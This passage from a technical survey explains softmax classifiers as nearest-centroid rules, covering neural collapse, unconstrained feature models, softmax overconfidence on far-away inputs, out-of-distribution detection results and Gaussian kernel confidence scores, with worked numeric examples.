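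Felix Arredondo and colleagues also compare the algorithms step by step. The soft update moves each centroid to a weighted average of all the points. As σ shrinks, it approaches the k-means update exponentially fast, provided no point is almost equally close to its two nearest centroids. The two algorithms stay close over a whole run only while that condition holds. When σ² exceeds the variance of the data in every direction, putting all the centroids at the overall mean is a local minimum, so the clusters can disappear.

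A supervised softmax layer computes the same proportions, but its loss uses F with the opposite sign. For an example of class y, multiplying the cross-entropy by 2s (with σ² = s) gives

2s × (−log p_y) = ‖z − c_y‖² − F(z)

Soft k-means makes F small, whereas cross-entropy makes the squared distance to the true class's centroid small compared with F. As s shrinks, the right-hand side approaches the squared distance to the true centroid minus the squared distance to the nearest one. This difference is zero for every correctly classified example, however far the example is from its centroid.

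The two objectives can even pull a feature vector in opposite directions. With one feature, centroids at −1 and 1, and s = 1, moving an example of the second class from 1 to 3 lowers its cross-entropy from 0.127 to 0.002 but raises its squared distance to its centroid from 0 to 4.

### The four parts of neural collapse

So far the features have been fixed, but in a deep network the extractor is trained along with the last layer. Papyan and colleagues found that when training continues long after the network classifies practically every training example correctly, the features of each class bunch together, and the class means and weight vectors settle into the same symmetrical arrangement. They named this process neural collapse.

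To state it, let μ_G be the average of all the training features, and call μ_k − μ_G the centered mean of class k. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, which is the average of (z − μ_k)(z − μ_k)ᵀ over the training examples, with k the class of each example. Collect the weight vectors in a matrix W and the centered means in a matrix M, and let ‖W‖ and ‖M‖ be the square roots of the sums of their squared entries. As training goes on:

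- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, equal lengths and angles: the lengths ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centered means tends to −1/(K − 1).
- NC3, self-duality: W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, so each weight vector becomes a multiple of the centered mean of its class, with the same factor for all classes.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the largest w_k·z + b_k becomes the class with the smallest ‖z − μ_k‖.

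The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Two classes sit opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. No other arrangement of K vectors makes all the angles equal and as wide as possible. It needs at least K − 1 dimensions. The angles get closer to right angles as the number of classes grows, with a cosine of −0.11 for 10 classes and −0.001 for 1,000.

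NC4 seems to follow from the other three parts, but these say nothing about biases. The condition in the previous section fills the gap. If w_k = α(μ_k − μ_G), then the choices s = 1/α and v = μ_G turn the centroids s·w_k + v into the class means. They reproduce the layer as long as

‖μ_k‖² + 2b_k/α is the same for every class

Papyan and colleagues prove that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 if the last layer either minimizes squared error or maximizes the margin for the given features.

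ReLU features can also meet the condition. Suppose the class means are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Their average is (1, 1, 1), so the centered means are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), with pairwise cosines of −½, as NC2 requires for three classes. The class means all have length 3, so equal biases are enough. The centroids then have no negative coordinates, so ReLU features can reach them.

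Under full collapse, the data single out one of the many sets of centroids that describe a softmax layer. These centroids also meet the k-means condition that was missing, that each centroid is the mean of the points assigned to it. Every training example and its centroid sit at the class mean, so the assignment step returns the labels and the update step changes nothing. But training reaches this state mainly by moving the points, which k-means keeps fixed.

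The centroids agree with the class means in position, but the variances differ. In the Gaussian reading of softmax, s is the variance of the features around each center. Under NC1 the measured variance goes to zero, while the usual penalty on large weights keeps α finite, so s = 1/α stays above zero.

### What Papyan and colleagues measured

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven standard datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They balanced the data by cutting MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet down to the same number of images per class, and they didn't use data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They trained 480 networks in all, trying 25 learning rates for each combination of network and dataset (10 for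 ImageNet) and keeping the one with the lowest final test error.

In all 21 combinations the measurements moved towards collapse. To test NC4, they counted how often the network's answer for a test image differed from the class whose training mean was nearest. They plot this over the course of training, and the curves fall towards zero. Of all their measurements, this one bears most directly on the nearest-centroid view, and it uses images that the networks had not trained on. However, it only compares answers, so a test image can lie a long way from every class mean and still count as agreement.

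The networks were not strong by present standards, partly because they were trained on a smaller dataset without augmentation. The best of the three classified 64% of ImageNet test images correctly at the end of training.

### Why this geometry minimizes the loss

Nobody has derived neural collapse from the training of a full deep network in general. The usual explanation replaces the feature extractor with a simpler model that treats each training example's feature vector as a free variable, as though the extractor could send any image anywhere. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) do this in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, also cap the average squared length of the weight vectors at E_W and that of the features at E_H. They leave out biases and assume equally large classes. The caps stand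 in for weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Without the caps, scaling everything up could always lower the loss further.

A short argument shows why collapse is the best solution in this model.

1. Fix the weights and replace all the feature vectors of one class by their average. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so this can't raise the loss, and it shortens the features on average unless they were already equal. The best solution therefore has one feature vector per class, μ_k, which is NC1.

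2. The loss of class k depends only on its leads over the other classes, (w_k − w_j)·μ_k. For a given average lead m over all pairs, convexity makes the loss smallest when all the leads are equal, and it is then log(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−m)). So the task is to make m as large as possible.

3. Write w̄ for the average weight vector. The average lead is Σ_k (w_k − w̄)·μ_k / (K − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two caps, it can't exceed K/(K − 1) × √(E_W·E_H). It reaches this value only if w̄ is zero and every μ_k is the same positive multiple of w_k. This is NC3.

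4. Equal leads now mean that ‖w_k‖² − w_j·w_k is the same for every pair. Swapping j and k shows that all the lengths are equal, and so all the dot products between different weight vectors are equal as well. Since the vectors add up to zero, the cosines must be −1/(K − 1), which is NC2.

For example, with three classes and both caps at 4, the largest possible average lead is 6 and the lowest possible loss is about 0.005.

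Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, use weight decay in place of caps and include biases. They prove that the collapsed arrangements are the only global minima when there are at least as many features as classes. When there are more features than classes, they also prove that every other point where the slope is zero has a downhill direction, so gradient descent has no worse local minimum to get stuck in. Their theory suggests that the last layer doesn't need to be trained. In a ResNet18, they fixed its weights to a simplex ETF and set the number of features equal to the number of classes, which cut memory use by more than 20% without losing test accuracy. For the same kind of model, *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) gives a minimum whose biases are zero if they are penalized.

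How much this explains depends on the simplification. A real extractor can't place its outputs freely, though a large one comes close on the training examples. The result also depends on how the model measures the size of the features. Fang and colleagues show that collapse doesn't emerge if any other power replaces the square in the cap on the features. And because the free variables belong to training examples, the model doesn't predict where a new input will land.

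### From class means to weight vectors

Seddik and Tamaazousti (2022), in *Neural Networks Classify through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations*, also derive NC3, but for random features that keep some spread. They assume that each class's features are Gaussian, drop the biases, and set the expected gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. This gives an equation linking each weight vector w_k to the means and covariances of all the classes. To solve it, they also assume near-optimal representations, in which the class means have equal lengths and are almost at right angles, and each class has a small spread that is nearly the same in all directions. Each w_k then becomes proportional to the centered mean of its class as the number of features grows.

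They tested this with a small image network with 512 features on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On MNIST, the assumptions held when the last step of the extractor was tanh, a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, but not when it was a ReLU. With the ReLU, the dot products between different class means were about as large as the squared lengths of the means, so the means were far from perpendicular. Both versions reached 99.6% test accuracy.

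With tanh, Seddik and Tamaazousti could replace the trained weights with the centered class means, after scaling them, and get matching accuracy at the end of training. With a ReLU, the weights and the centered means were less well aligned. This is compatible with the results of Papyan and colleagues, whose networks use ReLUs, because the assumptions are sufficient for the result but may not be necessary, and because Seddik and Tamaazousti trained for only 50 passes through the data (100 for CIFAR-100). Their replacement test also differs slightly from the nearest-class-mean rule. Without biases, the replaced layer picks the class whose mean has the largest dot product with the input's features, which identifies the nearest mean only if all the means have the same length.

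Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, looked at the last layers of trained networks of very different sizes.

| Network and data | Classes | Features | Cosine in a simplex ETF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, two MNIST digits | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| LeNet, five MNIST digits | 5 | 16 | −0.25 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 512 | −0.11 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 512 | −0.01 |
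| EfficientNetB0, ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,280 | −0.001 |

In all five networks, the biases tended to be small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the cosines between them clustered near the value in the last column. For a layer's own weight vectors to serve as centroids, the biases must be small and the vectors equal in length, so it is roughly right to say that softmax in these networks picks the class with the nearest weight vector.

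Weight vectors of roughly equal length can still produce visible errors. If two weight vectors at right angles have lengths of 1.0 and 1.2 and there are no biases, the border misses the halfway point by 9% of the distance between them. The cosines are also weaker evidence when there are many classes. Random directions in 1,280 dimensions have cosines of about 0, give or take 0.03, so an average near −0.001 hardly distinguishes a simplex ETF from chance.

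On ImageNet, Pearce and colleagues found that the cosines between related classes, such as different breeds of dog, depart from the average and are positive. In a simplex ETF, every pair of classes has the same cosine, but these networks use some of the same features for similar animals, and the centroids for those animals are closer together.

High accuracy doesn't require the symmetrical arrangement. Pearce and colleagues froze the last layer of a small LeNet in several configurations and trained the rest on three MNIST digits. Test accuracy stayed between 99.2% and 99.6% in every case. Cross-entropy was 0.014 for the symmetrical arrangement and 0.011 for a trainable last layer, compared with 0.079, 0.276 and 0.360 for three lopsided or crowded arrangements. The symmetrical geometry lowers the loss, as the theory predicts, but the extractor can adapt to almost any last layer well enough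 to classify accurately.

### New inputs do not collapse

A confidence score has to work on inputs that the network hasn't seen, and the evidence for NC1 on such inputs is poor. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, continuing well after they reached perfect training accuracy. They divided the spread of the features within classes by the spread of the class means. On the training images, this ratio usually fell towards zero, though it stayed noticeably above zero for some networks on the harder datasets. On the test images, it did not become negligible for any network or dataset.

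Hui and colleagues also tested a weaker claim, that the test features gather at K points even if some gather at the wrong one. To find the best K points, they ran k-means on the test features of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The remaining spread was smaller than around the class means, but it didn't vanish either. The stricter claim, that every new image lands exactly on the mean of its correct class, could hardly have held, because the features would then give the best possible answer even for a network trained on ten examples.

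When Hui and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features were more tightly clustered at the end of training, while the training features were less tightly clustered. So tight training clusters don't guarantee that new inputs will land close to a class mean.

This makes claims about the benefits of collapse harder to assess. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says neural collapse is often beneficial and can improve generalization. In the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations after the network had learned the training set, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and two of the three ImageNet networks got worse. Hui and colleagues also found a drawback. They trained a ResNet18 to tell animals from vehicles, then retrained it to name the eight kinds of animal and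 vehicle in the pictures. The more its features had collapsed in the first stage, the lower its accuracy was in the second, because collapse removes differences within a class.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and rejects the hypothesis, arguing that features in real networks, and in the part of the brain that recognizes objects, keep their variation within classes. The measurements above contradict this for training data at the end of very long training. For test data, or networks that stop training earlier, the claim agrees with Hui and colleagues and with the pictures in Pearce and colleagues' paper, where clusters are well separated but not reduced to points.

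### Rare classes and large vocabularies

The theory assumes balanced classes, and the symmetry breaks without them. Fang and colleagues considered ten classes, seven with many examples and three with few. In their model, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together as the imbalance grows, and become identical beyond a finite ratio. The loss then treats the small classes identically, so their best feature vectors coincide too, and neither the softmax layer nor the nearest-class-mean rule can distinguish them. Fang and colleagues then trained VGG13 networks on parts of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each large class. The weight vectors of the small classes became parallel at almost the ratio the model predicted.

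Language models break several assumptions. They have far more tokens than features, so their weight vectors can't form a simplex ETF. Some tokens are also vastly more common than others.

Extra dimensions would not make exact collapse possible, because the labels conflict. The words "the cat sat on the" may precede "mat" in one training text and "sofa" in another. If nothing else comes before them, the network computes the same feature vector both times, and that vector can't lie at the means of two classes. Hui and colleagues add that developers often train language models on less than one full pass through the data. Such a model doesn't see its training examples often enough to fit them perfectly, so it never reaches the stage at which neural collapse sets in.

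## Why can softmax be confident about a point far from every centroid?

Softmax in its distance form gives each class k a score of exp(−‖z − c_k‖² / (2s)), then divides that score by the sum of all the scores. Each score falls quickly as z moves away from c_k, but far from every centroid the sum is tiny as well, so confidence need not fall.

### The part of the distance that cancels

With s = 1, the exponent −½‖z − c_k‖² contains the term −½‖z‖², the only part that grows with the square of the feature vector's length. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the score of class k leaves

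p_k = 1 / Σ_j exp(−½ [‖z − c_j‖² − ‖z − c_k‖²])

The probability of class k therefore depends only on how much larger the squared distances to the other centroids are than the squared distance to c_k, and not on how far away c_k itself is.

The table continues the three-class example, with centroids c_1 = (1.5, 0.5), c_2 = (−0.5, 1.5) and c_3 = (−1.5, −0.5). The last three feature vectors belong to class 2, and all three classes tie at the origin.

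| Feature vector | Squared distances to c_1, c_2, c_3 | Distance to c_2 | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| (−0.5, 1.5), which is c_2 | 5, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.86 |
| (1, 3) | 6.5, 4.5, 18.5 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| (10, 30) | 942.5, 922.5, 1062.5 | 30.4 | 0.99995 |

When a feature vector moves from (1, 3) to (10, 30), its distance to the nearest centroid grows from 2.1 to 30.4, and the confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. A feature vector exactly at that centroid has a confidence of only 0.86. At (10, 30), the second-nearest centroid is just 1% further away, but the two squared distances differ by 20, which is enough to bring the confidence close to 1.

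With two classes, it is easy to say what confidence does measure. If the centroids are a distance D apart and z lies h units inside the border of class 1, then

log(p_1 / p_2) = D·h / s

Moving a point parallel to the border changes its squared distance to both centroids by the same amount, so the odds stay the same. With D = 4 and s = 1, a point one unit inside the border has odds of about 55 to 1, whether it is next to the centroid or a million units away along the border. Softmax confidence therefore measures how far inside the border a point is, and a point can be far inside the border and also far from all the data.

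Softmax confidence approaches 1, but never reaches it, along every ray inside a class's cone. The ray through (10, 30), for example, is 37 degrees from the direction of c_2. Hess and colleagues observe that confidence is high for feature vectors that are long and point in the direction of their centroid, but they incorrectly add that it reaches its maximum of 1 only if the two directions coincide.

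In the Gaussian reading of softmax, Bayes' rule divides by p(z), the overall density of feature vectors at z. The resulting probability assumes that the input belongs to one of the three classes and doesn't reflect how rare z is. If the classes are equally common Gaussians with variance 1, feature vectors near (10, 30) are about 10^199 times rarer than those near (1, 3), and this difference doesn't appear in the softmax probability. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) starts from the same equivalence between softmax and Gaussian classes, but scores an input by its density under the nearest class, without dividing by p(z).

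Rewriting a softmax in terms of distances therefore doesn't make its confidence depend on distance. A layer that explicitly computes −½‖z − c_k‖² and passes the results through a softmax can still be confident about a point far from every centroid, just as an ordinary linear layer can.

### Scaling an input up

The example moves the feature vector directly. In a real network, we can change only the input, which the extractor then maps to a feature vector. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for one large family of networks the extractor does not prevent high confidence on inputs far from the training data.

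The family consists of networks whose layers are linear apart from ReLUs and similar piecewise linear functions. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region the logits are Vx + a, where the matrix V, with one row per class, and the vector a are specific to that region. By Theorem 3.1, if no region's V contains two identical rows, then for almost every input x, one class's softmax probability at tx tends to 1 as the number t grows.

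The proof uses the ray of points tx that starts at the origin and passes through x. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, the logit of class k is t·(V_k·x) + a_k, where V_k is row k of V. The logit of the class with the largest V_k·x exceeds every other logit by an amount that grows linearly with t, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1.

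"Almost every" excludes inputs for which two rows tie for the largest product. In the three-class example, if the features are treated as the input, classes 1 and 2 have equal logits everywhere on the ray through (1, 2), so the confidence tends to ½ as the input moves outward along it. The condition on V is mild, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it unless its output is constant. In a very small network, the output can be constant along some directions. For example, a single ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so moving further from zero in that direction changes nothing. The result still applies to inputs outside that region.

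Temperature scaling can't fix this. Dividing the logits by T divides every lead by T, but a lead that grows without limit still does. At T = 10, the confidence at (10, 30) falls to 0.73, but at (100, 300) it is 0.99995 again. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these inputs have high confidence. By contrast, Hein and colleagues also prove that the class probabilities of radial basis networks become nearly equal far from the training data.

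The theorem doesn't apply to some newer networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that confidence can approach 1 only if the gaps between logits grow without limit. Layer normalization, which rescales each input's activations to a standard size, prevents this by keeping all later values bounded. Batch normalization may not, because it bounds the logits of the training data and an unfamiliar input can exceed those bounds. But even bounded logits can produce very high confidence. If every feature vector in the three-class example had a length of 31.6, the point (10, 30) would still be possible, and its confidence would still be 0.99995.

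Rashid and colleagues also tested this effect by multiplying random noise by 10,000 and feeding it to ordinary networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the noise. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the features of the same kind of network accepted none of it. The feature vectors still contained the information that the inputs were far away, but the softmax step discarded it.

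Their fix adds one more class, for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit is a weighted sum of the squared features with positive weights. This logit grows with the square of the length of z, while the ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the length, so far from the data it becomes the largest. This in effect restores a version of the ‖z‖² term that cancels in softmax. This network accepted none of the scaled-up noise either. An extra class with an ordinary linear logit was much less reliable, and its acceptance rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the dataset and the kind of noise.

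### Pixels have limits

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, but image pixel values have fixed limits. Hein and colleagues scale them to between 0 and 1 and acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to such inputs. Their experiments suggest that these limits reduce overconfidence less than one might hope.

One experiment measured the smallest multiplier that brought a network's confidence on uniform noise images to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Clipping the multiplied pixel values back to the permitted range made the images valid again, with many pixels at full brightness. Each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of these clipped images a confidence above 95%.

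Unaltered noise is less of a problem for some networks. The MNIST network's average confidence on smoothed noise images was only 0.46, and its confidence separated them from real digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. But when Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the image that gave the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, the average confidence rose to 1.000 and the AUROC fell to 0.031. The other three networks did just as badly on this test. So there are high-confidence regions without any digits among valid images too, even if random noise rarely lands in them.

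Training can push these regions farther out. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence throughout the neighborhoods of noise images, which reduced the average confidence in this test to between 0.01 and 0.16 and barely changed the error on familiar images. For MNIST, the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15, which is still finite, as the theorem requires. For CIFAR-100, the median stayed at 9.9.

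Pearce and colleagues argue from the limits on pixel values that the usual plot of softmax overconfidence is misleading. The plot has two input dimensions, and confidence rises towards its edges. The obvious way to make an outlier in such a plot is to magnify a training example, but unfamiliar photographs aren't magnified versions of familiar ones, and it isn't clear that a digit with brighter pixels should even count as unfamiliar. A two-dimensional input also contains almost no structure for the feature extractor to use.

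To make a more exhaustive search possible, they shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognizable pieces of the digits the network predicted. At least under random sampling, then, high confidence went mostly to patterns that partly resembled digits.

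### Feature length as an inverse temperature

If softmax ignores distance, its moderate success at detecting unfamiliar images needs another explanation. The one that Pearce and colleagues offer begins by writing each logit, without its bias, as

w_k·z = ‖w_k‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector. The length ‖z‖ multiplies every logit, so doubling it has the same effect as halving the temperature. Lengthening a feature vector without turning it makes the prediction more confident, and shortening it makes the prediction less confident.

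Unfamiliar images often produce short feature vectors. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to patches that match its pattern, and training shapes the filters to match patterns that distinguish the training classes. An image without those patterns tends to produce weak responses, or strong ones in unusual combinations. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three MNIST digit classes. The feature vectors of six sample digits had lengths between 8.1 and 10.0, while those of four FashionMNIST images had lengths between 1.3 and 3.9. Three of the four FashionMNIST images received a confidence below 0.7.

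The fourth received a confidence of 0.994, so the mechanism is unreliable even here. With the datasets swapped, a network trained on images of clothes gave two of four sample digits a confidence of at least 0.998.

The table above shows that this mechanism has little to do with closeness to a centroid. In the description with s = 1, the origin is 1.6 units from c_2, closer than (1, 3) is, yet it has the lowest confidence in the table. A short feature vector gets low confidence because it lies near the point where all the cones meet, which is about equally far from every centroid. When softmax gives an unfamiliar input low confidence, the reason is that the input lies near a border between cones.

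Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in a wider range of networks. Across eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers, predictions generally moved towards a constant prediction as the data became less familiar. This constant is the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. They measured how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a second, simple model to tell it apart from the training data.

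They traced this to the later layers. On rotated digits and noisy photographs, activations increasingly fell outside the directions that the next layer's weights respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The biases then dominated the output, and together they produced something close to the constant prediction. A softmax layer without biases is a simple example of this last step, since it gives every class a probability of 1/K at z = 0.

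Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) likewise notes that unseen images usually give shorter feature vectors, but adversarial and unrecognizable images can still activate a network's filters.

### The layout of the weight vectors

An unusual combination of features lowers the largest cosine between z and the weight vectors. Whether that also lowers confidence depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. Pearce and colleagues prove that confidence falls when the weight vectors are evenly spread, as in neural collapse, and there are two, three or very many classes. They also give a counterexample with unevenly spread weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). At z = (1, 0), which points along the third weight vector, the confidence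 is 0.665. Turning z away to (0.9, −0.44) raises it to 0.700, because the logit of the first class falls more than the logit of the third.

If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, softmax confidence detects an unfamiliar one only when its feature vector lies in the low-confidence strips along the borders between classes. These strips are wider when the weight vectors are evenly spread and the clusters are tight. A density score detects an unfamiliar input anywhere outside the clusters.

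To test this, Pearce and colleagues took the small networks with frozen last layers, trained on three MNIST digits, and measured how well softmax confidence separated the digits from FashionMNIST images. The arrangements had hardly differed in accuracy, but they did differ in how well they detected the FashionMNIST images. The AUROC was 0.989 for evenly spread weight vectors and 0.986 for a trainable last layer, compared with 0.736, 0.716 and 0.695 for the three poor arrangements.

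Low confidence on the familiar images probably caused part of the damage. In two of the poor arrangements, the cross-entropy on the digits corresponds to a typical probability of only about 0.76 and 0.70 for the true class. When real digits score that low, even moderate confidence on an unfamiliar image makes it hard to distinguish from a digit. The experiment was small, with three runs per arrangement, two passes through the data and one unfamiliar dataset. But it does show that two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their confidence is, and that ordinary training finds one of the better arrangements.

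### How much of the failure is extrapolation?

Softmax confidence can miss an unfamiliar input that lies far from every centroid, but it can also miss one that the extractor maps to the same place as a familiar input. In the second case, no score computed from the feature vector can separate the two. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each problem impairs the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

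They trained a ResNet18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Their softmax score was entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes and did slightly better than the largest probability. They compared it with the density of a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features. They attributed the density score's gain over softmax to extrapolation, meaning feature vectors in high-confidence regions away from the training data, and its remaining shortfall from a perfect score to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. In the table, one point is 0.01 of AUROC.

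| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to feature overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

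The paper reports an overlap of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but an AUROC of 0.893 implies 10.7 (100 − 89.3), and only 10.7 is consistent with the reported mean of 7.4.

On average, overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation. This was true for the three sets of color photographs, but extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simple grayscale datasets.

The division between the two causes is only as accurate as the density estimate. If the Gaussian mixture fits the features badly, the points lost to the poor fit are counted as overlap, even though a better score could have recovered them. Pearce and colleagues tuned the mixture at length, but 4.2 points is still best read as a low estimate for extrapolation and 7.4 as a high one for overlap. A smaller problem is that the extrapolation figure includes cases in which familiar images get low confidence because their classes are hard to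 tell apart.

Both losses almost vanished in a second test, which used an EfficientNetB1 trained first on ImageNet and then on one of five specialized datasets: satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Softmax entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.995, and the density score's rounded to 1.000. Telling satellite images from flowers is easy, so these results aren't strong evidence for pretraining.

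### Harder tests since 2021

Later experiments support the view that the problem often lies in the feature vectors. Besides the scaled-up noise, Rashid and colleagues tested their networks on six more realistic sets of unfamiliar images for each training dataset. Averaged over the five training datasets, softmax confidence accepted 47% of the unfamiliar images and the Gaussian mixture accepted 39%. On MNIST, however, the mixture accepted 48% and softmax only 11%. A density score that rejects every far-away input can therefore still accept many unfamiliar images, because most of them aren't far away in feature space.

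Pretraining is a partial remedy. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers, many of them pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet or on other large collections. One of their sets of unfamiliar images, NINCO, consists of natural photographs that contain nothing from any ImageNet class. The table shows the share of these photographs accepted as familiar based on softmax confidence, for four kinds of network with and without pretraining on the larger ImageNet.

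| Network | Accepted without pretraining | Accepted with pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 63.8% | 38.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 69.5% | 48.2% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 66.7% | 61.0% |

Pretraining helped in each case, by 6 to 25 percentage points, but never came close to solving the problem. The 44 networks accepted 58.9% on average, and even the best, a large pretrained transformer with 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet, accepted 29.0%.

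Müller and Hein also contradict the idea that unfamiliar images generally produce shorter feature vectors. Noise and single-color images did so in most of the networks they examined, but the feature vectors of NINCO photographs were often longer than those of ImageNet photographs, with or without pretraining. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues, who mostly studied altered or unusual examples of the classes a network had learned, such as noisy photographs and sketches. A sharp photograph of an unknown animal shows fur, eyes and legs, so it can activate the same filters as a photograph of a known animal. The length of its feature vector then raises the confidence, and only an unusual combination of features can lower it.

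## What does a Gaussian kernel score keep that softmax discards?

Softmax divides each class's score by the sum of all the scores, and this division removes the effect of being far from every centroid. Hess and colleagues leave the division out. Their Gauss-confidence for class k is

κ_k = exp(−‖z − c_k‖²)

The Gaussian kernel score κ_k is 1 when the feature vector z is at the centroid of class k and falls towards 0 as z moves away. The K scores don't have to add up to 1, so an input far from every centroid scores near 0 for every class. The class with the nearest centroid still has the highest score.

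The general form of this Gaussian kernel score is exp(−γ‖z − c_k‖²), where γ sets how fast the score falls, and Hess and colleagues use γ = 1. Let S(z) be the sum of the scores of all K classes. The distance form of softmax, with s = 1/(2γ), is p_k = κ_k / S(z), and therefore

κ_k = p_k × S(z)

Softmax therefore discards S(z). If the classes are equally common Gaussians with variance 1/(2γ) around their centroids, S(z) is proportional to the density of feature vectors at z. In the three-class example, with γ = ½, S falls from 0.14 at (1, 3) to about 10^−200 at (10, 30).

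### Centroids that the features can reach

With ReLU features, the centroids from Theorem 1 are a poor choice for such a score, because some of them may have negative coordinates, which no input can produce. In the three-class example, no input could then give class 3 a Gauss-confidence above exp(−2.5), or about 0.08. Hess and colleagues instead use the class means, which lie where the data are and have no negative coordinates. The predictions can then differ from those of the softmax layer, unless neural collapse has made the two agree.

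Class means alone wouldn't produce useful scores, because squared distance adds up over all the features. If each of 512 features varies around its class mean with a standard deviation of only 0.1, a typical squared distance is 5.12 and the Gauss-confidence is 0.006. A retraining procedure called tailoring is meant to reduce these distances. It computes the class means, fixes them as centroids, and then adjusts the feature extractor to minimize the total squared distance from each training example to the centroid of its true class.

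Since −log κ_y = ‖z − c_y‖², the second step maximizes the product of the Gauss-confidences of the true classes. The centroids must stay fixed; otherwise the extractor could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point.

Tailoring also makes γ = 1 workable. Nothing else ties that value to the scale of the features, and doubling every feature would raise each score to the fourth power, turning a score of 0.76 into 0.33. Hess and colleagues call the retrained network a Gauss network. Other researchers train networks with kernel outputs from the start.

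### Three output rules near and far

The table compares three ways a network can turn its distances into scores, using the three-class example. We set γ = ½ so that the softmax column repeats the confidences from the previous section.

| Feature vector | Distance to nearest centroid | Softmax of −γ × squared distances | Softmax of kernel values | Largest raw kernel value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
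| (−0.5, 1.5), which is c_2 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| (1, 3) | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| (10, 30) | 30.4 | 0.99995 | 0.33 | about 10^−200 |
| Limit far away, for K classes | | 1 | 1/K | 0 |

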